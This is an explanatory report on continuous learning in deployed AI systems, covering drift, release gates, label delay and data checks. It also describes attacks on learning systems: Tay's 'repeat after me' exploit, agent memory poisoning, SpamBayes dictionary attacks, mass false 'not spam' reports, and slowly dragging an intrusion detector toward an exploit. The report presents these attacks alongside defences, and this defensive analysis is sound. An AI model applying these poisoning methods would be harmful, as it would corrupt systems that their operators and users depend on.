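# Continuous learning in deployed AI systems: validating data and models while they change

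## What it means for a deployed model to keep learning

Continuous learning means training an AI system while it is in use, on data from that use. A machine-learning model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. Most developers of large language models train a model, save a copy of its weights (a checkpoint), test that copy and release it. The released model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same until the next release. If training continues after release, the model in use diverges from the one that testers examined, and its users supply part of its training data. Chatbots mostly do not adapt to their users in this way, but social media feeds already do something similar, as Transformer's early 2026 news article *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

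### The definition and the scale

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI terminology, defines continuous learning as "incremental training of an AI system" that happens "on an ongoing basis during the operation phase" of its life cycle. It lists "continual learning", the usual term in research papers, as a synonym. Because the definition requires training, it excludes systems that only store notes about their users. But it sets no minimum frequency and does not require that the data come from the system's own use, so a model that its developer updates every night from purchased data would qualify. Most of the safety questions concern operating data, meaning the inputs, outcomes and user reactions that an operator records while the system runs. Outsiders can influence the training through this data.

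In practice there is a range of arrangements between a model that never changes and one that changes with every input.

| Arrangement | When the weights change | What testers can examine before users meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Never | The exact checkpoint in use, for as long as they like |
| Periodic retraining | Every few weeks, months or years, when the developer decides | Each new checkpoint, over days or weeks |
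| Frequent automatic retraining | Every few hours or days, on a schedule or after an alarm | Each new checkpoint, mostly with automated tests |
| Update after every input | All the time | The starting checkpoint and the learning rule |

Many operators combine full retraining with incremental updates. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on a European Union code-hosting site, describes organisations that rebuild a model monthly or yearly and make smaller updates in between for urgent changes. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, has retrained its Composer model as often as every five hours. The term "online learning" does not refer to the internet, and AI Engineer, a site for practitioners, uses it only for updates from single examples or small batches as they arrive.

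Writers disagree about where on this range continuous learning begins. O'Reilly's *Continuous ML*, a handbook chapter, includes systems that retrain on periodic batches. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, excludes new versions released by the provider because they lack continuous and autonomous adaptation. For anyone validating the system, the label matters less than how long after training the model reaches its first user.

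### Changed weights, stored memories and retrieved documents

A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has usually learned nothing in the ISO/IEC sense, because the model's weights have not changed. Software around the model has saved a note in a database and added it to the model's input along with the new message. Retrieval also leaves the weights unchanged, since the system only looks up a relevant text and adds it to the input.

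Pacchiardi and colleagues use "continual learning" more broadly than ISO/IEC and separate three levels: information that builds up within one conversation, information that the system writes to an external store, and changes to the system's parameters, including its weights. They represent a system's answer to an input *x* as drawn from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is everything the system carries over from the past, including earlier messages, stored notes and weights. In a frozen system with no memory, *z* never changes, so a test result for *x* on release day still describes the system a month later. Learning at any of the three levels changes *z*, which can change the distribution of answers to the same input.

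Some levels of learning are much easier to repair than others. Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) notes that an operator can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody has a reliable way to remove only a harmful pattern that training has spread across the weights. Stored notes can also be attacked. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in the American research organisation's catalogue of attacks on AI, describes adversaries who get an AI agent to save their instructions in its memory and so change its behaviour persistently. However, an investigator can read the memory afterwards and remove the bad entry.

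### Why operators accept a moving model

Frozen models go stale because of drift, a change over time in the data that a system meets. Sometimes the inputs change: a bank's fraud model, which learned mainly from payments in shops, begins to see mostly online purchases. In statistical notation, *P*(*x*) has moved. Sometimes the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, *P*(*y* | *x*), as when a harmless pattern of payments becomes the mark of a new fraud. New inputs leave the old lessons true but thin where the new cases lie; a new relation makes the old lessons false. O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production* presents continual updating as the way to adapt to both. (Some writers also call the model's own movement away from its tested state drift. Retraining is the cure for drift in the data and the cause of the model's movement, so it helps to keep the two apart.)

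The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem for language models with a hypothetical coding assistant whose training ended in January. It has no information about software libraries released in March, cannot learn a team's coding conventions, and repeats a mistake that its users have corrected a hundred times. Incremental training on new data is an established method, so Transformer goes too far when it claims that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. The European training text treats incremental training as one of two common strategies, and recommends full retraining mainly where an operator wants to remove biases that have built up over many small updates.

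A deployed model can get some of the benefit of continued learning without new weights. It can look up the March libraries in a retrieved manual and the team's conventions in a stored note. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects that scaling up systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a separate solution. He may be right about chatbots. The case for retraining is much stronger for systems like fraud detectors, which have less use for notes because they need statistical patterns that nobody has written down.

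### One record's way through the loop

Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model on its own results. A customer pays 400 euros to an online shop. The model takes the amount, shop, place and time and returns a fraud score. The bank lets the payment through and stores a record. Nobody knows yet whether the score was right, so the bank can't validate the model. It can only check the form of the data, such as whether a field is missing or the date is possible, which software does in milliseconds.

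Whether the bank learns that a charge was fraudulent depends on the customer, who may dispute it when the statement comes or never notice it. A label is the correct answer that training uses as its target, and the label delay is the time between a model's output and the moment that answer becomes known. If disputes take thirty days to come in and the bank releases a new checkpoint every five hours, 144 releases go out before the bank knows how the first one did. An operator who cannot wait has to train on a faster signal, such as a click, an accepted suggestion or a thumbs-up, which measures something slightly different from what the operator cares about. Even a slow label can be wrong, because "ground truth", the recorded target value, need not match the real-world value, as ISO/IEC note. The bank's records, for example, will count every fraud that a customer overlooks as an honest payment.

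Before training on the record, the bank can run a second data check, this time on the label and on how the record compares with others. ISO/IEC define data quality checking as an examination for completeness, bias and other factors that affect usefulness. The bank can test completeness quickly but needs longer to judge intent. If a gang makes a hundred small payments to its own shop and nobody disputes them, the result is a hundred complete, correctly labelled records that together train the model to treat the shop as safe. An investigator might connect the accounts given a week, but an automatic pipeline that trains the same night can only apply rules written beforehand.

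Then comes the weight update. In the simplest form of training, each step is

new weights = old weights − *η* × ∇*L*(old weights; *x*, *y*)

where *L* measures the model's error on the new record, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. Only the new record appears in the formula. Nothing in it holds the model to what it could do before, and since the same weights serve old tasks and new ones, a long run of such steps can wipe out earlier abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting; they first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer. Mixing old records in with the new ones reduces it, at the price of longer training. For a language model the abilities at risk include its refusals of harmful requests, which, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses, sit in the same weights as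 everything else.

From here on, this report discusses validating the model. The release gate is the set of tests that a new checkpoint must pass before it replaces the one in use. A short update cycle weakens this gate because it leaves time for fewer tests. If testers run *n* independent cases and see no failure, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. To rule out rates above one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 cases without a failure, which would take one reviewer fifty hours at a minute per case. In a five-hour cycle, that reviewer can check only 300 cases, enough to rule out failure rates above about one in a hundred. Automated tests are faster, but they check only for failures their designers thought of. Pacchiardi and colleagues judge it infeasible to fully test a general-purpose system after every update when it adapts often and separately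 for each user.

ISO/IEC require test data to be separate from training data, so the bank must hold some operating records back from training. But those records also become outdated as the data drifts. A gate that uses only last year's payments will detect forgetting but miss a failure on this year's fraud, so the bank must keep collecting new test cases, whose labels are delayed as long as those for the training data.

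A released checkpoint becomes part of a larger system of payment limits, alert thresholds and staff who phone customers, and it can disrupt that system even if it passed its own tests. If the bank blocks every payment that scores above 0.8, and the new model gives slightly higher scores overall, the call centre's workload may double by the afternoon. The bank can check for this before release by running the new model alongside the old one on live payments, without acting on the new scores, for as many days as the schedule allows. The system's approval is also affected, because a regulator, an outside assessor or an internal committee granted it based on evidence about an earlier checkpoint. Renewing that approval after a change, known as recertification, usually requires people to read documents, and most recertification processes are already too slow for a weekly release cycle. Fraunhofer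 FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* calls certification at a single point in time inadequate for fast-changing systems and proposes continuous auditing instead. The mismatch between the speed of releases and recertification is real, although the German institute is promoting its own method here.

After release, the bank monitors the whole system: complaints, blocked payments and, after thirty days, disputes. The current European edition of the standard, published by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2026), lists "continuous validation" and "re-evaluation" as separate life-cycle stages after ordinary monitoring. If something looks wrong, the bank can roll back to an earlier checkpoint. Rollback needs a saved checkpoint that people have good reason to trust, and when labels arrive late, the fault may be older than the last ten candidates. Rollback also leaves the data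 unchanged, so unless somebody removes the gang's hundred payments from the training pool, the next update will train the model on them again.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

The gang's attack was data poisoning, which means supplying training data chosen to make the model behave as the attacker wants. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* includes changes to the data and to their labels, and warns that the resulting weakness may stay hidden until an input contains a particular trigger. It lists two ways to introduce poisoned data, through the supply chain of data and software or through prior access to the victim's systems. Continuous learning adds an easier way, because an attacker can supply the data as a customer.

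"Model poisoning" has two meanings in the literature, and they call for different defences. Some writers use it for the result of data poisoning, a model whose weights have been corrupted by bad training data. Others mean tampering with the weights or weight updates directly, for example by altering a checkpoint file or sending false updates to a model that many devices train together. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's entry on poisoned models, lists remedies for both under one heading, including code signing, which adds a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change to the model. This lets an operator reject a tampered file, but it doesn't protect against poisoned data, because the operator unknowingly trains on that data and then signs the resulting model.

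### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft's Tay, an early public example of a chatbot that users turned against its maker, shows how hard these causes are to tell apart afterwards. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, describes the hope that Tay would learn from its conversations and become smarter. Microsoft's pitch, quoted in Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Users soon had it praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust. Tay went offline less than a day after its launch (Snopes, 2016), having posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to a Verge report that Zeus News reproduces.

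Microsoft's explanations changed over two days. An emailed statement printed by Snopes said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited "a vulnerability in Tay" and admitted a critical oversight, but did not say what the vulnerability was. He also wrote that his team had built in a lot of filtering, though Fortune had found no sign of automated filters on racist terms. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing five days later, and it tweeted about drugs.

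Much of Tay's worst output required no learning. A user who wrote "repeat after me" could make Tay post whatever came next, and The Verge found that many of the nastiest tweets were copied this way. IFLScience, a science news site, mainly blamed this weakness, while the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) blamed poor software testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held that Tay began by repeating users and then learned to offend unprompted. According to MITRE's case file, as reproduced on PromptRiskDB, attackers used the repeat function to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay later produced similar language in conversations with innocent users. Wikipedia notes that it is not publicly known whether the repeat function was built in or learned.

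The best evidence that Tay learned is a handful of replies that nobody dictated. In an otherwise dull exchange, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism," according to text from The Verge preserved in the AI Incident Database. The repeat function cannot explain that reply. Training on users' tweets could, but the reply dates from launch day, so the training would have had to take effect within hours. The joke could also have come from the material Microsoft used to build Tay, which The Washington Times (2016) reported was public data and work by staff who included improvisational comedians. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people, which sounds more like stored memory than a change of weights. Microsoft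 could have narrowed the possibilities by putting the Gervais question many times to the launch checkpoint, saved before any user had spoken to Tay, but Lee's post mentions no such test.

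## Checking data as it arrives in recommendation and advertising systems

Advertising systems were learning from their users years before Tay. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google estimated the chance that a person would click on a search advert. The model made billions of predictions a day and trained on new clicks as they came in. Systems that recommend videos or products work in much the same way. They score items for each user, show those with high scores and record what the user does next. People could not read that many records, so engineers had to work out which checks software could make on its own.

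### From a click to new weights in minutes

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built a system called Monolith to shorten the time between a user's action and a change in the model (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022). When the app shows an item, the system logs the features, which are the facts about the user and the item used to make the prediction. It logs the user's actions separately. Entries from the two logs can arrive out of order, so a program called the online joiner matches them by a key unique to each request. Someone may buy an item days after seeing it, so the joiner stores the longest-waiting features on disk and looks there when it doesn't find a match in memory. The joined record, with the action as its label, goes to the machines that train the model.

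Users ignore most of what they see, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the unclicked items. If 2 per cent of items get a click and the system keeps one in ten of the rest, clicks make up about 17 per cent of the training data. Monolith corrects for the inflated share when it serves predictions.

The new weights then have to reach the machines that answer users. A ByteDance model can take up several terabytes, most of it in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent one user, video or other item. About once a minute, Monolith sends out only the embeddings that have changed. If 100,000 have changed, the update is about 400 megabytes. The neural-network weights that all users share change more slowly, so Monolith sends them once a day, when traffic is low. The model in use therefore combines embeddings that are about a minute old with shared weights that may be a day old.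 Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss of quality from this. But a tester who copied the model would have a combination of weights that was in use for only about a minute. The paper also describes no check that new weights must pass before they are used to answer users.

ByteDance also gave up some reliability. The engineers had expected such fast updates to need frequent backups, but they found almost no loss of quality with one backup a day. If a model is spread over 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of failing on a given day, one machine fails about every ten days. With 15 million daily users spread evenly over the machines, each failure loses one day's feedback from 15,000 people, which Liu and colleagues consider acceptable. Their calculation covers random machine failures. If a logging fault sends wrong labels to all 1,000 machines, the last clean backup may be a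 day old or older, and restoring it discards everyone's feedback since then.

To measure how much frequent updates help, Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of public advertising data from the company Criteo and ran it on two more days of data. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Without updates the model scored about 79.4 per cent. Updates every five hours raised this to 79.66, hourly updates to 79.78 and half-hourly updates to 79.80. They conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but in their simulation hourly updates achieved over nine-tenths of the gain and would have left an operator most of an hour to check data. A live test on one ByteDance advertising model found a much larger advantage for continuous training, between 14 and 18 per cent in AUC on each of seven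 days, but the paper does not report how out of date the comparison model was.

### Schemas and comparisons between batches

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) presents a general system that Google's engineers built to check incoming data. The system starts from a schema, which lists the fields each record should contain, with their types and permitted values. For an advertising record, the schema might require a country from a fixed list and a numeric price above zero. Software drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers correct it. The system raises an alert if a new batch lacks the country field or contains a country not on the list.

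A batch can satisfy the schema and still look odd as a whole, so the system also compares each batch with the previous one. For a field with a limited set of values, it works out the share of records with each value and takes the largest change:

*d*(*p*, *q*) = max over *i* of |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of value *i* in the two batches. Suppose phones fall from 60 to 52 per cent of records, tablets rise from 10 to 11 and computers from 30 to 37. The largest change is eight percentage points, so *d* is 0.08, and a team that has set its threshold at 0.05 gets an alert. Engineers can understand such a threshold without statistical training. A standard significance test would be less useful here because large batches make tiny differences significant. With a million records in each batch, it would flag a share that had moved from 50.0 to 50.2 per cent.

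The system uses the same measure to compare training data with serving data. Often one program computes a feature for training and another for live predictions, and the two can disagree, for instance if one gives prices in euros and the other in cents. The model then receives inputs unlike those it trained on. The team behind Google's app store made this comparison and found features that were present in the training data but always missing from the live logs. Fixing this raised the app installation rate from the store's main page by 2 per cent. By 2019, hundreds of Google teams were using the system to check several petabytes of data a day.

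Comparing each batch only with the previous one misses gradual changes. A share that rises by one percentage point a day never reaches a five-point alert threshold, even though it rises thirty points in a month. Comparing each batch with a fixed reference batch catches such changes, but it also produces alerts whenever customers genuinely change their habits.

### Testing the model on each record before training on it

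A batch can pass all these comparisons while the model's predictions get worse. Google's advertising team used progressive validation to measure the predictions. The model predicts the outcome of each new record, and software scores the prediction before the model trains on the record. Every record is used for both testing and training, so the team doesn't need to hold any back. The method adds very little computation, because computing a weight update requires a prediction anyway.

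For a predicted click probability *p*, the loss is −log *p* if the user clicked and −log(1 − *p*) if not, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. McMahan and colleagues collected these losses by the hour, and separately by country, search topic and page layout, because predictions can improve slightly overall while getting worse in one country.

They also warned against judging a model by its loss alone. If 2 per cent of adverts get a click, even a model that always predicts the true probability has an average loss of about 0.098. If the click rate rises to 4 per cent, that model's loss rises to 0.168. Click rates change over a single day, so the loss can rise by 70 per cent when nothing is wrong. The team therefore compared each model with a baseline model on the same records.

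### A false batch that passes

Suppose a shopping app shows an umbrella on the left and sunglasses on the right to 100,000 people in a rainy hour. An app update has swapped "left" and "right" in the click log, so the joiner assigns every click to the wrong product.

| | Correct log | Switched log |
|---|---|---|
| Times each product appeared | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Missing or invalid fields | None | None |
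| Share of all records with a click | 2% | 2% |
| Click rate, umbrella | 3% | 1% |
| Click rate, sunglasses | 1% | 3% |

The switched batch satisfies any schema. Its distance *d* from the previous rainy hour is zero for both the product field and the click field, because only the pairing of products with clicks is wrong. Inspecting individual records reveals malformed data, such as a negative price or a date in 2062, but it would not reveal this fault, because some people do click on sunglasses in the rain and each record is therefore plausible.

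A stricter check could track each product's click rate and raise an alert when the umbrella's rate fell from 3 to 1 per cent. However, a correct log would show the same fall if the sun came out. The model should learn the new pattern if the weather caused the fall, but not if the faulty log did. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) cites this ambiguity between corrupted data and real drift as a reason why automatic systems need responses other than retraining.

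Progressive validation also detects the switch, but only briefly. A model that has correctly learned the rates of 3 and 1 per cent has an average loss of 0.095 on the correct log and 0.107 on the switched one. After enough training on switched records, the model learns the error and predicts 1 and 3 per cent, so its loss returns to 0.095 and the alarm stops. Comparing it with a frozen baseline is then misleading, because the updated model recommends sunglasses in the rain but has a loss about a tenth lower than the frozen one.

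Finding the fault requires information from outside the log. An engineer could tap the umbrella on a test phone and look up the resulting record, or the shop could compare the logged clicks with visits to each product's page. Both checks are quick, and once someone has devised them, software can repeat them every hour. Checking labels one at a time would not work, because clicks are noisy responses, as *On the Factory Floor* (2022), an account of Google's advertising models, points out. If a person has a 3 per cent chance of clicking, a click and a non-click are both correct labels. If a seller pays people to click on its own products, even the test phone will not reveal the problem, because those clicks really happened.

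### Purchases that arrive days after the click

Some labels are wrong only for a while. A person who clicks on a sofa advert on Monday and buys the sofa on Friday appears in Monday's data as someone who bought nothing. If the operator trains on that data on Monday, the model learns that the click did not lead to a purchase. If the operator waits thirty days, the labels are nearly complete, but the model has learned nothing from the past month. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system built for the advertising business of the video company Kuaishou, describes this trade-off between fresh and complete labels.

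They express the error as a product:

purchase rate seen after one hour = purchase rate after thirty days × share of those purchases made in the first hour

Suppose 4 per cent of people who click on a pizza advert buy within thirty days, and the same is true of a sofa advert. If 90 per cent of the pizza buyers but only 5 per cent of the sofa buyers buy within an hour of clicking, labels collected after one hour will show purchase rates of 3.6 and 0.2 per cent. A model trained on those labels will predict that a click on the pizza advert is eighteen times as likely to lead to a purchase. Nobody can tell from the labels alone whether few people want a product or people just take longer to buy it.

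Researchers have been correcting for this since at least 2014, when Olivier Chapelle proposed treating a recent click without a purchase as possibly too early to judge. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, trace the later methods, which include updating labels when purchases arrive, giving records different weights and, from 2022, dividing the waiting period into intervals. Their own model takes the last approach. It might have separate outputs for a purchase on the first day, in the rest of the first week and in the rest of the month. A three-day-old click without a purchase then counts as a "no" for the first day, and the training ignores it for the later intervals. Each output estimates the chance of a purchase in its interval, given none before. If the three estimates are 2, 1 and 1 per cent, the overall chance is

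1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.04

The first output can learn from yesterday's clicks, but the last still depends on clicks that are a month old.

Kuaishou's system, TWICE, trains on each click after one hour. A second, smaller model learns from late purchases how long buyers take, and the main model uses its estimates to allow for purchases still to come. In a simulation on the company's own data, training directly on one-hour labels gave an AUC of 0.908, and training with advance knowledge of the final labels, which no real system can have, gave 0.923. TWICE reached 0.919, closing about 73 per cent of the gap. Li and colleagues report that in an eight-day trial on a tenth of live traffic, TWICE brought in 1.9 per cent more revenue than the previous model, and the ratio of predicted to actual purchases improved from 0.961 to 0.990. The company was testing its own product, but it compared TWICE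 with a production model that already corrected for delays.

Even then, the researchers had to wait for the thirty-day window to end before computing the results. The correction also assumes that similar buyers still take about as long to purchase as they did before, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true in production. If a payment service failed and purchases came in late, the estimates would be wrong while the operator still had no final labels to check them against.

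How much a model's performance suffers from not waiting for final labels depends on how the loss is measured. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) reports that, on about 16 million clicks from Criteo, a simple model trained on short-window labels scored about two percentage points of AUC lower than one trained on final labels, and that the gap closed when the window reached thirty days. That test used a fixed dataset, so waiting had no downside. Li and colleagues replayed the clicks from the same public logs hour by hour and found a gap of only 0.7 points between one-hour and final labels.

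### How operators check these pipelines now

The checks that Google described in 2019 are now the first of several steps. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* covers safeguards introduced in the first half of 2025. The platform it describes runs over 20,000 training jobs a month and retrains many models daily or weekly. Uber's software checks field types and distributions as data arrives, counts missing values and tests whether training and serving compute features the same way.

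Uber then shadow tests the candidate model by running it alongside the current one on live data, as the bank could do with its fraud model. When Uber published its account, it did this for over 75 per cent of its critical online uses. A model that passes gets a small share of real traffic, and the platform returns to the previous version if error rates, response times or processor load exceed set limits. Uber says faults used to persist for days and it now finds them within hours.

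These steps would have helped only partly with the umbrella problem. Uber's fully automatic shadow testing looks for changes in predictions, so it could have flagged a new model whose predictions suddenly shifted toward sunglasses, but an engineer would still have had to find out why. The limits on response time and processor load would not have triggered a rollback, because a model that makes wrong predictions runs as fast as any other. In a separate post on its drift detector, Uber estimates that tests on individual columns of data could have caught almost half of its past data incidents.

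Meta (2024) reports that its advertising systems also check labels for unusual changes over time and automatically keep the affected data out of training. This can stop a model from learning that customers have lost interest when in fact the purchase log is broken. To detect clicks switched between products, the check would have to track each product separately, but it would then also react to changes in demand caused by the weather.

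Sadeghian and colleagues tested a controller that chooses its response by itself. It treats evidence from features and labels separately because it can check features at once but can measure accuracy only up to the newest labelled record. It retrains only if it finds drift, has enough labels and has measured a fall in accuracy. The new model then goes through a two-stage trial on live traffic, and the controller rolls it back if it fails. The researchers predicted that the controller would match or beat simpler policies everywhere, but tests on thirteen data streams contradicted this. When one retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, removing the trial and the rollback that depends on it improved the overall score on eleven of the thirteen streams. On a stream with artificially corrupted features, the controller did roll back, yet it still did worse than policies that kept retraining.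 At higher retraining costs, it beat three simpler policies at once on four streams, each within a limited range of costs.

This is evidence that caution has a drawback, since a model on trial or on hold is not adapting. But the experiments counted every wrong prediction equally. That may be fair for a shop that occasionally shows the wrong product. An operator who fears one disastrous hour more than many hours of slightly stale predictions would have to weight the errors differently before dropping the trial.

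## How attackers steer spam filters and intrusion detectors that keep training

Attackers can deliberately mislead spam filters and intrusion detectors (which look for attacks in network traffic) because these systems learn from data that attackers help to produce. Researchers have been measuring how much influence this gives attackers since the 2000s, mostly on models simple enough to analyse mathematically.

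### Poisoning a filter with correctly labelled spam

SpamBayes is a spam filter that learns from word counts. By 2008 people had downloaded it more than 700,000 times. That year Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested how an outsider could attack it. They assumed an organisation that retrains the filter about once a week on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can only send mail to the organisation, and writes the text of each message but not its headers. The organisation correctly labels all of these messages as spam.

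Correct labels do not prevent the damage, because of how SpamBayes scores words. If *s* is the share of spam messages that contain a word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that contain it, then

score = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

A score near 1 indicates spam, and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail. Suppose a firm's training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "gearbox" appears in 2 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones, giving it a score of 0.09. Then 101 attack messages arrive, each containing most of the dictionary. "Gearbox" now appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score jumps to 0.83. SpamBayes softens the jump a little by pulling the scores of rare words towards a preset value. The score of a word that already appears in thousands of messages would hardly change, but most words are rare.

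In the experiments, 101 such messages made up 1 per cent of a training set of 10,000. When they contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old discussion network, the filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues expect most users to give up on the filter at that error rate, which would expose them to the spam it used to catch. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

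The Usenet version of this attack is easy to spot because its messages are so long. When they made up 2 per cent of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together, so each was about 300 times as long as an average original message. A size limit would stop them. Nelson and colleagues expect that attackers could adjust their messages to get around it, but they did not test this.

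A second attack uses fewer words to block one message. To keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid, a contractor might send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. The researchers sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 (they call this 16 per cent of the training mail, although 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000). When the attacker had guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60 per cent of the targets.

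### Rejecting messages by their effect on the filter

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, which tests each message by training on it. The software draws 20 messages from the original training mail, then trains one filter on them and another on the same 20 plus the new message. It compares the two filters on 50 other messages and repeats the procedure five times. If the new message makes the filter noticeably worse, the software excludes that message from the training data.

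The test separated dictionary attacks from ordinary spam perfectly. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. However, the experiment was small and covered only seven variants of one attack. It did not test an attack that spreads the same words over hundreds of messages of normal length, which would reduce the effect of each message.

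The defence needs at least five training runs and 250 test classifications for every incoming message. This takes little time for a filter that counts words in 20 messages, but testing each record separately is not feasible for a recommendation model that trains on millions of clicks an hour. An operator would have to test whole batches and would not know which records to remove from a bad one.

The defence failed against the attack that targeted a single message, because the damage affects a future message, such as the rival's bid, and the 50 test messages all come from the past. The test also requires a starting set of mail that no attacker has touched. Honest spam can have an effect as large as 4.4 lost verdicts, so an operator who lowered the threshold to catch subtler attacks would start to reject genuine examples.

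When someone on the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adding the defence to the program, Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand, but an automatic weekly retraining job involves no such human judgement.

These attacks also work on models that are trained only once, where the same 101 messages would have done the same damage. But weekly retraining gives the attacker more chances. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the organisation's checks, and the attempts are independent, 52 weekly attempts have a 93 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Between attempts, the attacker can look for signs of what worked. The attacker can also divide a large change into small steps, each of which looks harmless compared with the week before.

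### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

Gmail's users can correct its spam filter by reporting a message as "not spam", which gives attackers a way to supply the label as well as the message. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's own defences, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any of them changed what the filter let through. (Ratings of chatbot answers offer a similar opening.)

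Bursztein recommends three countermeasures. The first is to limit how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Suppose 10,000 honest users each report one message, and a spammer with 1,000 accounts reports 100 messages from each. The spammer supplies 91 per cent of the reports. If Google counted at most five reports per account, the spammer's share would fall to 33 per cent. The spammer could then buy more accounts, and Bursztein notes that such limits have helped create a black market in them.

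The second countermeasure is to run the old and new classifiers on the same mail and measure how many verdicts change, much as Uber does in its shadow tests. This catches a sudden shift, but each step of a slow one can stay below the alarm level. The third is to require every new classifier to judge a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages correctly before release. Because the collection doesn't change with the incoming data, this test eventually catches slow shifts that affect the kinds of message in the collection.

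Bursztein also advises operators to give attackers as little feedback as possible, and to give it late. Operators of spam filters can't follow this advice completely, because anyone can open an email account, send a message to it and see which folder it lands in.

Some attackers use feedback to harm a third party. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings to lower its ranking in the app stores. Bursztein therefore warns against penalising anyone based on user feedback alone.

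### Why a detector that forgets is cheaper to move

The effect of slow poisoning is easiest to calculate for a very simple intrusion detector. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analysed one that turns each network request into a point in space. The detector stores the mean of *n* normal points, accepts any new point within a distance *r* of that mean, and raises an alarm for the rest. It trains on the points it accepts to keep up with changes in normal traffic.

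The attacker wants the detector to accept an exploit, a request that takes advantage of a software flaw, which lies outside the boundary. So the attacker first sends harmless requests that lie just inside the boundary, on the side nearest the exploit. Each one pulls the mean, and the boundary with it, a little closer to the exploit. For a new point with weight *w*, the update is

new mean = old mean + *w* × (new point − old mean)

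The attacker's most effective point lies exactly *r* from the current mean, so it moves the mean by *w* × *r*. How far the attacker can move the mean with *i* points therefore depends on the weights.

If the detector keeps its whole history, every new point counts for less than the one before. The weights are roughly 1/(*n* + 1), 1/(*n* + 2) and so on, and the total shift is

*r* × [1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*)] ≈ *r* × ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

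If the detector instead gives each new point the fixed weight 1/*n*, so that old points gradually fade, every attack point moves the mean by the same amount and the total is

*r* × *i*/*n*

Solving each formula for *i* gives the number of points an attacker needs. The values in the table are for *n* = 1,000 and an attacker who supplies every new point.

| Shift of the mean | Points needed if the detector keeps all history | Points needed with fixed weights |
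|---|---|---|
| 0.18 *r* | 197 | 180 |
| 1 *r* | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 *r* | about 19,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 *r* | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Keeping all history makes a detector harder to poison, but it also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in traffic. Suppose normal traffic shifts by little enough that the detector still accepts it. With fixed weights, each new point closes a thousandth of the remaining gap, so closing 95 per cent of it takes about 3,000 points. With all history kept, it takes 19,000, because only then do new points make up 95 per cent of the total. The 3*r* attack takes the same numbers of points, since both depend on the sum of the weights that new points receive. The fixed-weight detector therefore adapts about six times as fast, but takes about a sixth as many points to poison. A larger *n* slows both adaptation and poisoning.

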